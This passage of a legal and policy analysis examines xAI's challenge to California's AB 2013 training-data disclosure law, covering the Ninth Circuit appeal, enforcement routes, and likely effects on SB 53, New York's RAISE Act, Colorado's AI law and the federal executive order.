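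These complaints are in some tension with xAI's property claim. To show a taking, the company has to argue that AB 2013 requires it to reveal secrets, while its vagueness claim is that it cannot tell what the law requires. A litigant may argue both in the alternative, and xAI hedges in its motion, writing that the provisions "appear to" demand the sources and sizes of its datasets. But California can answer both claims by reading the law to require only general descriptions, which makes it clearer and protects more secrets.

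### An objection that belongs to someone else

Judge Bernal refused to consider the question about licensed systems because xAI "has been clear that it is presenting an as-applied, not facial, challenge". This is surprising because xAI's motion had also called the law vague on its face. The most likely explanation is that xAI's lawyers narrowed the claim later, in the reply brief or at the hearing. Alternatively, the judge may have treated the vagueness claim as limited to xAI's own situation because the speech and property claims always were.

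Under the narrower claim, xAI had to "actually face such a conundrum" itself, and a victory would have protected only xAI from enforcement.

A facial claim might not have helped xAI much, however. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a business to which a law clearly applies cannot complain that the law is unclear for others. xAI builds its own models and offers them to Californians, so it is clearly a developer. Facial challenges are also difficult because the challenger has to address the law's effects on everyone it covers. For example, a trade association had persuaded a district judge to suspend all of California's law on the design of online services for children. Eight days after Judge Bernal's order, the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) that the association was unlikely to succeed in its facial challenge to the law's definition of covered businesses.

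As-applied claims are easier to adapt to the evidence. xAI could describe a particular dataset, under seal if necessary, and explain why it cannot tell whether the law requires the company to mention that dataset. For example, it could identify data it examined during development but never used for training. That would present its best textual objection as the concrete problem Judge Bernal asked for.

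### Who could enforce the law, and for how much

AB 2013 specifies no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because that statute covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of almost any other law, including one without its own enforcement clause.

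| Who may sue | Condition | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general and district attorneys | None beyond a violation | Civil penalties, an injunction, and repayment of money to customers |
| Some city attorneys and county lawyers | Generally in places with a city of more than 750,000 people, or with the district attorney's consent | The same |
| Private individuals and businesses | They must have lost money or property because of the violation | An injunction and repayment, but no penalties or damages |

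The maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation is trivial for xAI if a missing summary is one violation, but judges have considerable freedom in how they count violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. AB 2013 does not specify whether an inadequate summary is one violation, one per model, or one per customer. Anyone who deliberately disobeys an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law also risks penalties of up to $6,000 per violation.

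Private lawsuits would be harder to bring. A Grok subscriber might claim that they wouldn't have paid for the product if they had seen a proper summary, but someone who uses the free version has paid nothing. An author who suspects that xAI trained on their novel would have to show that the inadequate summary caused a financial loss, not just that the training did.

xAI's argument about arbitrary enforcement has some force because different parties could enforce the law, and a district attorney in one county might accept a summary that a city attorney elsewhere considers too thin. Having multiple possible enforcers also limits what xAI could gain from its lawsuit. Bonta is the only defendant, so an order against him would not obviously stop a customer from suing under the Unfair Competition Law.

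### California would not rule out a lawsuit

xAI feared that California would find its precautionary disclosure of 30 December 2025 inadequate. If the state had announced that the document was good enough, most of xAI's fears would have disappeared, and perhaps its right to sue as well.

California did not do that, even in the filing that Judge Bernal requested after the hearing. The state submitted it on 27 February, according to PPC Land. xAI responded on 2 March that the state still owed the court and the company an answer about its plans, as Weld reported in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

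California's refusal to tell the court that xAI was safe gave the company standing, and it is also xAI's best practical argument that the law is vague. In its opposition, reported by MLex, California had said that the statute "provides sufficient guidance about what must be disclosed". But if the state's lawyers could read xAI's short, public summary and still not decide whether xAI complied, developers can hardly be expected to know.

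But the state may have stayed silent for other reasons. Law enforcement agencies rarely promise not to sue, even under clear laws, because they may later learn new facts. California could not tell from the document alone whether xAI had left out a source. It may also not have wanted to approve one company's summary before reviewing the others.

Bonta's office has been willing to confront xAI over other matters. In January 2026, the month xAI filed its motion, he demanded that the company stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual images of real people and of child sexual abuse material, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office was also "beefing up" its expertise in AI. Neither step concerned training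 data summaries, so they are weak evidence of what he will do under AB 2013.

When Sokhansanj wrote about the lawsuit in January, the attorney general had neither issued guidance on AB 2013 nor enforced it. Popular AI's 30 November account still described enforcement as a future possibility and mentioned no action against any developer.

### What official guidance could do

The attorney general could resolve many of xAI's questions in a few pages. He could say, for instance, that developers may group their datasets into categories and measure them in tokens, that a yes or no is enough for the "whether" topics, and that developers need not mention data they rejected before training. He could also publish a sample of an acceptable summary, or a form like the European one.

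In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court said that a federal court hearing a facial challenge to a state law must consider an enforcement agency's narrowing interpretation of it. The town's lawyer had written guidelines on which goods needed a licence, and the justices saw no reason to assume that officials would enforce the rule absurdly. Similar guidance for AB 2013 would make it much harder for xAI to claim that it can't tell whether the law requires 100 words or 100 pages.

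Guidance from Bonta could not give xAI complete certainty, though. In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to rely on the Nebraska attorney general's narrow reading of the state's abortion law, partly because it did not bind state courts or local prosecutors. Local prosecutors and customers suing under California's Unfair Competition Law could likewise argue for a stricter reading than Bonta's. Only California's courts or legislature could settle AB 2013's meaning for everyone.

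Guidance that required more detail could instead help xAI. If Bonta required the names of individual sources, or each dataset's share of the whole, developers could fairly object that they couldn't have known this from the words "high-level summary." xAI would also have evidence, which it now lacks, that California wants details xAI considers secret. *FCC v. Fox* suggests that the state could not punish developers for summaries they had posted before the guidance.

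Unequal enforcement would be even more damaging. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all described their sources in broad categories. If California accepted such descriptions from two of them but sued the third, it would have to point to a real difference between the documents.

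## The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

xAI appealed on 17 March 2026, thirteen days after Judge Bernal's order. Litigants in federal court normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal, but Congress made an exception for orders that grant or refuse an injunction. The appeal, No. 26-1591, therefore concerns only whether xAI should be protected from AB 2013 while its lawsuit continues. By 28 November, ten days after the hearing, the Ninth Circuit had published no decision, according to Popular AI.

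### From March to November

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 March | xAI appeals |
| 14 May | xAI files its opening brief |
| 15 July | California responds |
| 22 July | California's supporters file amicus briefs |
| 4 September | xAI replies |
| 18 November | Three judges hear the case in Pasadena |

The Ninth Circuit's rules set a fast timetable for appeals of this kind, with 28 days for the opening brief, 28 for the response and 21 for the reply. In this appeal, the intervals were 58, 62 and 51 days. Extensions are common, but taking about twice the standard time to file its first brief does not help X.AI's claim that it is suffering irreparable harm.

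AB 2013 stayed in force throughout the appeal. An appeal does not suspend a law by itself, although the appeals court can order a temporary halt. Morrison Foerster reports that when business groups challenged California's two climate disclosure laws, the Ninth Circuit halted one of them, SB 261, in November 2025, about a year before it ruled on the appeal. xAI had no such order, so it still had to comply with AB 2013.

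Meanwhile, Judge Bernal paused the case in his own court. The pause spares both sides from collecting evidence under a legal test that the appeal may replace, but it also means they have not been using discovery to fill the gaps he identified in March. Appeals judges generally consider only the evidence that the trial judge had, so most of what developers have disclosed since February, including xAI's European summary for Grok 4.5, is unlikely to affect the appeal much.

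### How appeals judges review such an order

The Ninth Circuit reviews the refusal of an injunction for "abuse of discretion", which includes an ordinary mistake about the law. Under *United States v. Hinkson* (2009), decided by an eleven-judge panel, the appeals judges first decide for themselves whether the trial judge used the correct legal rule. If he did, they ask whether he applied it in a way that was illogical, implausible or without support in the record. They do not reverse him merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently.

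xAI's speech claim benefits most from this procedure. Whether the summaries are commercial speech and which level of scrutiny applies are legal questions, so the panel owes Judge Bernal's answers no deference. The same is true of the burden of proof. xAI's complaint that he relied on speculation about what California might later prove is strongest as a claim of legal error, because it concerns which side should lose when evidence is missing.

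The property claim is harder to revive on appeal. Judge Bernal rejected it largely because xAI had not said enough about its own datasets, so the panel would have to find that he misread the record or demanded the wrong kind of proof. The vagueness claim depends partly on the meaning of "high-level summary", which is a legal question. But Judge Bernal also wanted evidence of how the industry uses the law's terms, and the panel might agree that he needed it.

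### The hearing in Pasadena

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Rawlinson asked whether citizens may reasonably want to know what goes into AI models.

It would be difficult to deny that citizens can reasonably want to know how a company made its product, and xAI's written argument does not depend on denying it. The company argues that even a reasonable wish to know is "consumer curiosity", which does not justify compelling anyone to speak. How much that wish helps California depends on which test applies. Under *Zauderer*, it might be most of what the state needs. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would still have to connect it to a substantial interest, and under strict scrutiny the state would need far more. The passage that MLex quoted from California's July brief concerned consumers choosing between models, not citizens in general.

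Judge Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI had raised the same problem in its Supreme Court brief, with its examples of watches, bankers and cars. The Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions and California's argument suggest three possible limits. The table shows how each would apply to xAI's examples and to AB 2013.

| What a state might demand | Limit: facts, not opinions | Limit: the company's own product or operations | Limit: a close connection with the customer's choice |
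|---|---|---|---|
| Rolex's reasons for its prices | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Bankers' working hours | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| A carmaker's opinion of a rival's SUV | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| The sources of a model's training data | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |

California can give Judge Forrest a workable answer by combining the three limits and arguing that a state may demand facts about a company's own product that bear closely on whether to buy it. Together, the limits exclude both the bankers' hours and the carmaker's opinion, which no single limit does. They might still let a state ask for Rolex's reasons, which is unsurprising because the Ninth Circuit has already let Oregon ask drug companies for theirs. The court's November ruling on climate disclosures used much the same combination for investors. However, the last limit would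 require California to address the dispute over whether the summaries are useful.

Neither question shows how a judge will vote, because judges often press the side they agree with to find the limits of its argument.

The panel has no deadline. CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of 2026, but that may be optimistic. The Ninth Circuit heard *NetChoice v. Bonta*, an appeal over California's law on addictive social media feeds, on 2 April 2025 and decided it on 9 September. At the same pace, xAI would have a decision in late April 2027. The panel could also wait for the Supreme Court to decide whether to hear the Oregon drug-pricing case.

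### What the panel could decide

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) told the Ninth Circuit that the court's reasoning, "not merely its result", would matter for AI governance. If the panel affirms, xAI gets no injunction and must keep posting summaries, whatever the reasoning. But the reasoning would determine what xAI can still argue and what other judges must follow, as would whether the opinion is published. Only a published opinion sets binding precedent. It binds later Ninth Circuit panels and the district courts below them on pure questions of law, even in an appeal over a preliminary injunction.

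The panel could affirm because xAI has not presented enough evidence. That reasoning would fit the property claim, on which Judge Bernal doubted that xAI had met what he called a "heavy burden", as quoted by Bloomberg Law. xAI could then return to his court with better evidence and ask again.

On the speech claim, the panel might uphold the refusal to block AB 2013 because nobody yet knows how well the law serves its purpose. That would let a state benefit from gaps in its own justification. Although it would look modest, a published ruling on that basis would make it harder for anyone to block a speech law early, whether or not the law concerned AI.

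**Affirmance under Zauderer.** This would be the state's best result, and California did not have to appeal to ask for it. The panel would have to hold that the lenient test covers a factual disclosure on a company's website even when it isn't part of an advertisement or sale. xAI could then do little with its speech claim except try to prove that the summaries are unduly burdensome, though its other two claims would continue.

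LASST argues that such a ruling could stand even if the Supreme Court took up *Stolfi*, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions on mobile phones and sugary drinks are older and independent of it. The rule that *Zauderer* applies beyond cases of deception is indeed independent of *Stolfi*, but those decisions would help California less if the Supreme Court limited commercial speech to offers of a sale. LASST also mistakenly writes that Judge Bernal himself relied on the *Zauderer* framework.

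The panel could affirm under *Central Hudson* by keeping Judge Bernal's test and supplying the finding he did not make, that California has probably shown a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. The climate ruling offers a model for this. xAI would still have a real chance at trial, where it could try to prove that customers do not use the summaries or that a law requiring less disclosure would serve them as well. Other states could require similar disclosures but should expect to defend them with evidence.

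**Return to the district court under another test.** If the panel finds a legal error, it can set aside the order and have Judge Bernal decide again. He might have to apply strict scrutiny, or keep *Central Hudson* and put the burden on California. Even though xAI would have won the appeal, AB 2013 would stay in force unless a court temporarily blocked it. California would get another chance to explain the law, knowing what it had to prove.

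The Ninth Circuit could also send the case back for reconsideration under *Zauderer*, but that would probably be a formality, since Judge Bernal has already hinted that AB 2013 would pass that test.

**An injunction limited to xAI.** The panel could instead find that xAI will probably win and order an injunction, as the Ninth Circuit did for X Corp. in 2024. It would first have to address the other requirements for an injunction, which Judge Bernal never weighed. Those requirements matter little for the speech claim, because the Ninth Circuit generally accepts xAI's view that a probable First Amendment violation largely satisfies them. They matter more for the property claim, because the usual remedy for that claim is money.

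The injunction would stop Bonta from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI, but not against other developers. xAI sued only on its own behalf, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court told federal judges not to give broader relief than the plaintiff needs. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to post summaries while xAI could stop. If the injunction rested on a published holding that the summaries are not commercial speech, other developers could sue and rely on that holding, so the difference might not last long. If it rested on a secret that xAI had identified, other companies would gain little.

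An early injunction can also end a case by leading to a settlement. After the Ninth Circuit ruled for X Corp., California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts of its social-media law.

The panel could also block only some of the twelve topics. The climate ruling blocked only some of the state's requirements, so accounts of it differed. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reported a setback for the state, while Morrison Foerster stressed that the core duties had survived. Companies covered by those duties had to file their first reports the day after the ruling. A similar ruling on AB 2013 would shorten the summary xAI has to write, but xAI would probably still have to disclose the sources and sizes of its datasets.

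The losing side will have 14 days to ask for a rehearing, by the same three judges or by a larger panel, and 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. A Ninth Circuit decision normally takes effect only after the time for seeking a rehearing expires, so if xAI wins, it would remain subject to AB 2013 for at least a few weeks after the ruling unless the panel orders otherwise.

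## What lawyers and policy analysts say the case means for other AI transparency laws

Commentators on both sides of the debate over AB 2013 mostly agree that the lawsuit matters for other laws. Supporters of disclosure worry that a win for xAI would undermine several states' AI safety laws. Opponents hope the courts will stop states from making companies disclose whatever information a state thinks the public would like to have. How much the case could affect other laws depends on how they differ from AB 2013 in what companies must disclose and to whom.

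### What the March ruling did and did not establish

Judge Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, and he thought xAI might still win on its speech claim. Some accounts wrongly say that he upheld the law. The AI Law Wiki calls the decision the first federal ruling "upholding a state AI transparency law", and MLex, summarising a brief by California's supporters, also described it as upholding AB 2013.

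The order has little formal authority elsewhere either, because no other judge has to follow a district court's decision. A judge hearing a challenge to a different AI law can adopt Judge Bernal's reasoning or ignore it. Only a published Ninth Circuit opinion would change that. The Open Markets Institute more accurately calls the appeal one of the first federal appellate tests of state transparency rules for AI.

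Jason Loring, the Jones Walker lawyer who warned against reading the order as approval of the law, thinks the order has considerable practical effects. Developers must comply while the litigation continues, which could take years. He also sees AB 2013 as part of a larger system in California. In his view, the summaries create a record, the attorney general's new AI programme builds the expertise to evaluate it, and investigations follow when a disclosure looks inadequate.

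Loring adds that authors suing AI companies over copyright could use the summaries as evidence, since they have had to fight for such information in discovery. The summaries posted so far make this doubtful, because a statement that the data "may" include protected works is of little use to a plaintiff.

### The fear of a broad ruling

William Simpson (2026), an associate at the law firm Crowell & Moring, analysed the case for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He warned that the appeal could lead courts to strike down, or at least greatly weaken, transparency laws across the country. He is worried because transparency requirements have become central to AI regulation as the political will for stricter rules has faded. If a state can't require AI companies to disclose information, there may be few other measures its legislature would pass.

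In January, before the ruling, Sokhansanj called the lawsuit a preview of arguments that companies could use against later laws. He thought xAI's chances were poor on the facts of this case, partly because its argument about the exemptions was weak and AB 2013 does not require developers to report on bias. But xAI also wants courts to limit the lenient *Zauderer* test to misleading advertising or offers of a sale. Sokhansanj pointed out that such a limit would cast doubt on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the safety of the most advanced models, and on disclosure rules in finance, the environment and public health.

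He was somewhat reassured that the Supreme Court had recently declined to review graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which left the lower courts' broad reading of *Zauderer* in place. That is less reassuring now, because in June the justices asked for the federal government's views on Oregon's drug-pricing law.

The experts whom Transformer interviewed in July were the most alarmed about the case's consequences, though they expected California to win. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared the lawsuit to an existential risk, which is unlikely to materialise but would be terrible if it did. Benjamin Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) was concerned about the lawsuits themselves, because if companies keep asking for injunctions, nobody can predict which laws will be in force from one month to the next. Both organisations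 signed the same brief supporting California, so they have a reason to emphasise the stakes.

Transformer also reported that even the *Central Hudson* test would give companies a stronger basis for suing than the lenient test does. That seems right, so California could win the appeal and still leave other states with more to prove. The article overstates the reach of a decision by three Ninth Circuit judges when it says that strict scrutiny here could endanger nearly any disclosure law. The judges have to follow the court's earlier decisions on mobile phone warnings and, unless a larger panel rehears it, its November ruling on disclosure of companies' own emissions. Even if they held that training data summaries are not commercial speech, the phone warnings and emissions disclosures would keep their present legal status, though a Supreme Court ruling could endanger many more disclosure laws.

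### The case for firmer limits

Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, hopes that the Supreme Court will do that. He calls disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool". A ban may be expensive or unpopular, and doing nothing may also be unpopular. A disclosure law lets a politician claim to have acted at almost no cost to the state, while companies bear a cost that voters never see.

Morgan also objects that Oregon's law requires a drug company to describe all the major factors behind a price increase, when the company can never be certain that its account is complete enough to avoid a penalty. He thinks that making the company explain its pricing to its competitors does the same harm as corporate espionage. He expects states to use this power against any industry that becomes unpopular enough, and he praises xAI's Supreme Court brief for making that point.

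The argument about incentives is a serious one, and it fits AB 2013 fairly well, since the state set up no agency to read the summaries and the law has been in force for eleven months without any reported enforcement. If legislators give up nothing by requiring disclosure, courts are the main check on requirements that do no good, and a lenient test weakens that check. But a law isn't unconstitutional just because it costs the state little, and Morgan's other complaints depend on the detailed explanations that Oregon requires. A developer can write the high-level summary that AB 2013 requires without explaining its business strategy.

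xAI's brief extended the warning to Coca-Cola's secret formula and to employees' private discussions about whether a product will succeed. It argued that under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the number of steps between a piece of information and a customer's purchase no longer matters. The court's climate ruling has since answered part of this, but the formula and the discussions concern a company's own product, so xAI could say that the ruling does not protect them.

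Some free-speech and digital-rights groups share business groups' distrust of compelled disclosure. X Corp.'s 2024 challenge to California's social-media reporting law had support from the free-speech group FIRE (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression*, 2024), the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2024). None of these briefs concerned AB 2013, and a group can object to reports about hate speech and disinformation without objecting to dataset summaries. Free-speech groups are also divided, since the Knight First Amendment Institute supports California in xAI's case.

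The Oregon case may matter more than xAI's for companies outside California. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, reported that legal experts expect the case to affect more than drug companies if the justices rule on the limits of compelled disclosure.

### How far the reasoning carries

The precedents suggest asking whether another law requires companies to state facts or judgments, and whether they must address the public or a regulator. California's SB 53 has two rows in the table because it does both.

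| Law | What companies must provide | Facts or judgments | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | A summary of training data | Mostly facts | The public | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, safety frameworks | An account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks | Largely judgments | The public, with redactions | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, incident reports | Notice of serious safety incidents | Mostly facts | A state agency | In force since 1 January 2026 |
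| New York's RAISE Act | Similar frameworks and incident reports | Both | The public and the state | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 942 | Markings in AI-generated images, video and audio, and a free tool to detect them | Facts | Anyone who comes across the content | Legislators postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 covers developers that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

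The incident reports are easier to defend. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services if it loses control of a model and someone is injured as a result. That is a fact about the company's own operations, and the report does not go on a website. PPC Land reported that Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a direct disclosure to the public, so a court might not apply his reasoning to incident reports. But the social-media law in *X Corp.* faced strict scrutiny even though companies reported to an official, because it concerned contested opinions.

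The frameworks required by SB 53 are more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than AB 2013 is. A developer might write that its model would become dangerous if it could guide a novice through most of the steps of making a biological weapon, and that its filters reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Experts disagree about both judgments. The closest precedent may be the Ninth Circuit's November finding that SB 261, California's law on climate-related financial risk, was probably unconstitutional because it required subjective assessments of a speculative question. An AI company could make nearly the same argument against SB 53.

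California could reasonably answer that SB 261 made companies assess how a global problem might affect them, whereas SB 53 concerns dangers from a company's own product and lets the company set its own thresholds. But the state would find it hard to argue that the frameworks are product information for consumers, because few people choose a chatbot based on the risk that someone else will use it to make a weapon. If the Ninth Circuit upholds Judge Bernal's order because the summaries help customers compare products, the decision will give SB 53 only limited protection.

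On the other hand, California has less need of the commercial speech doctrine to defend SB 53. Preventing mass casualties is a far more compelling interest than helping people choose software, so the state could at least make a serious case under strict scrutiny. It would still have to show that the law is narrowly tailored, but the restriction to the largest developers would help.

SB 53 also avoids much of the property dispute. Sokhansanj notes that companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and that the state leaves them out of its own public reports. He calls this a safety valve, though he concedes that it may defeat part of the law's purpose. He and Loring both think AB 2013 is more vulnerable to a takings claim because it covers models released before the legislature passed it. A developer that trains a new model today knows about SB 53 in advance.

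xAI posted its AB 2013 summary in a long PDF that is a safety framework, and its lawsuit challenges only the requirement to publish the summary.

New York revised the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, so the same arguments apply to it. But New York is in the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), which LASST cites, the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* and upheld Vermont's requirement to label light bulbs that contain mercury, even though the purpose was to keep mercury out of landfills and no one had deceived customers. A light bulb label is much simpler than a safety framework, but New York would start from a better position than a state that had to argue for *Zauderer* without such a precedent.

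SB 942 has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It requires large providers to put a hidden marking in generated images, video and audio, identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation, and to let users add a visible label. This information is factual, and hardly any of it could be a trade secret. The law's weakness is its connection with a sale, because someone who receives a generated picture from a friend is not buying anything. The picture may also be a political cartoon, which receives the First Amendment's fullest protection. California could reply that the marking records which product made the image and leaves the cartoonist's message alone. If the Ninth Circuit adopted xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech, that reply would no longer be enough for the law to be judged under a lenient test.

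A win for xAI on its other claims would matter less to these laws, as Transformer's experts also thought. A ruling that AB 2013 exposes a particular secret, or that "high-level summary" is too vague, would have very little bearing on a case about incident reports or markings in images.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026, five weeks after losing in California, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over Senate Bill 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act. The law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six constitutional claims and argued that the law would make developers give up the search for objective truth and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice.

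According to the law firm Baker Botts, xAI's main speech claim against Colorado's law was about having to change Grok's training and answers, and the company separately objected to disclosing how it reduces bias. Both objections are stronger than their counterparts in California because Colorado's law was openly about discrimination and exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", while xAI has to infer from committee reports that AB 2013 is about bias.

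No judge has ruled on any of these claims. The federal government joined the lawsuit on xAI's side on 24 April, and all the parties then agreed to a pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved it the following Monday. The order bars Weiser from acting on any violation, by xAI or any other company, that occurs before the fifteenth day after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI had not yet made that request.

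Colorado then replaced the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the compulsory risk assessments. It gives people notice when such a system is involved, and some rights if the decision goes against them.

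Davis Wright Tremaine counts xAI's lawsuit among the reasons for the change, but Polis had already called for amendments when he signed the original law in 2024. Baker Botts notes that his working group published a proposal on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued.

The new law still deals with training data, in a way that avoids several of xAI's complaints about California:

| | AB 2013 | Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 |
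|---|---|---|
| What developers disclose about training data | Twelve topics | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
| Who receives it | The public | Businesses that use the system |
| Trade secrets | No exemption | No duty to disclose them |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general, local prosecutors and some private parties | The attorney general only |
| Chance to correct a violation | None in the law | Generally 60 days, until 2030 |

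The seller gives the information to a business customer, so the disclosure is close to a commercial transaction even on a narrow definition. The business may also be better able to use the information than a member of the public who reads it on a web page. But journalists, authors and rival customers learn nothing, so if California adopted this model, it would give up the wider benefits that supporters claim for AB 2013.

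xAI may have little left to sue over. The privacy group EPIC, which supports California in the other case, thinks that the replacement could make some or all of the Colorado claims moot. The new law also excludes language systems used only to provide information, which may cover most of what people do with Grok.

The lawsuit is still open. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file a new request for an injunction by 11 June, but the court's order gives the company until 28 days after the final adoption of rules implementing the law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing on draft rules for 26 October, and the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the required rules. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on 16 November, shows neither a new motion nor a ruling. The pause also covers any replacement passed in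 the same session, so the new law could take effect in January while Weiser is still unable to enforce it.

Colorado agreed to the kind of temporary relief that Judge Bernal refused xAI in California. The agreement sets no legal precedent, but as an example to other companies it supports Rashkovich's worry that a company can delay a law by suing, even if it loses.

### The federal executive order and the Justice Department

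President Donald Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eighteen days before xAI sued California. According to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, the order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, required a review of those laws, and made some federal funding, including broadband grants, depend on whether states comply with federal policy.

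The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) addresses compelled disclosure in two places. One of them requires the Commerce Department's review to identify state laws that may force AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI raised this same objection to AB 2013. The order does not invalidate any state law, and the president cannot do so by decree. A court has to find the law unconstitutional, or Congress or a federal agency with the necessary authority has to override it.

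The other provision tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would displace conflicting state rules. This is hard to reconcile with the first provision, because the First Amendment restricts the federal government as much as it restricts California. If xAI persuaded the Supreme Court that a company may stay silent about how it trains its models, a federal standard that covered training would face the same objection.

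When the Justice Department announced that it was intervening in the lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, it relied on the Equal Protection Clause and argued that the state was making companies discriminate by race and sex. It has not used the disclosure argument in court against Colorado. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), connected the intervention with the administration's wider campaign against state AI laws.

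Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described the move as the department's first intervention in a case about state AI regulation. The department had therefore not joined the California lawsuit by late April, when Judge Bernal had already ruled. A brief supporting xAI's appeal would normally have been due about a week after the company's own brief of 14 May, but Transformer's July account of the appeal mentions none.

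The department's absence doesn't necessarily mean that it agrees with California. A federal civil rights statute gives it an automatic right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important, and the judge in Colorado let it join on that basis within a day. xAI made no equal protection claim against AB 2013, so the department couldn't use that statute to join the case. It could still have filed an amicus brief without permission.

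The administration will probably have to take a position on the underlying legal question soon, because the Supreme Court has asked the administration's Solicitor General for advice on Oregon's drug-pricing law. The administration's hostility to state AI rules gives it a reason to side with the drug companies and, indirectly, with xAI. But federal agencies require disclosures about food, medicines and securities, and the government would have to defend those requirements under whatever test it recommends.
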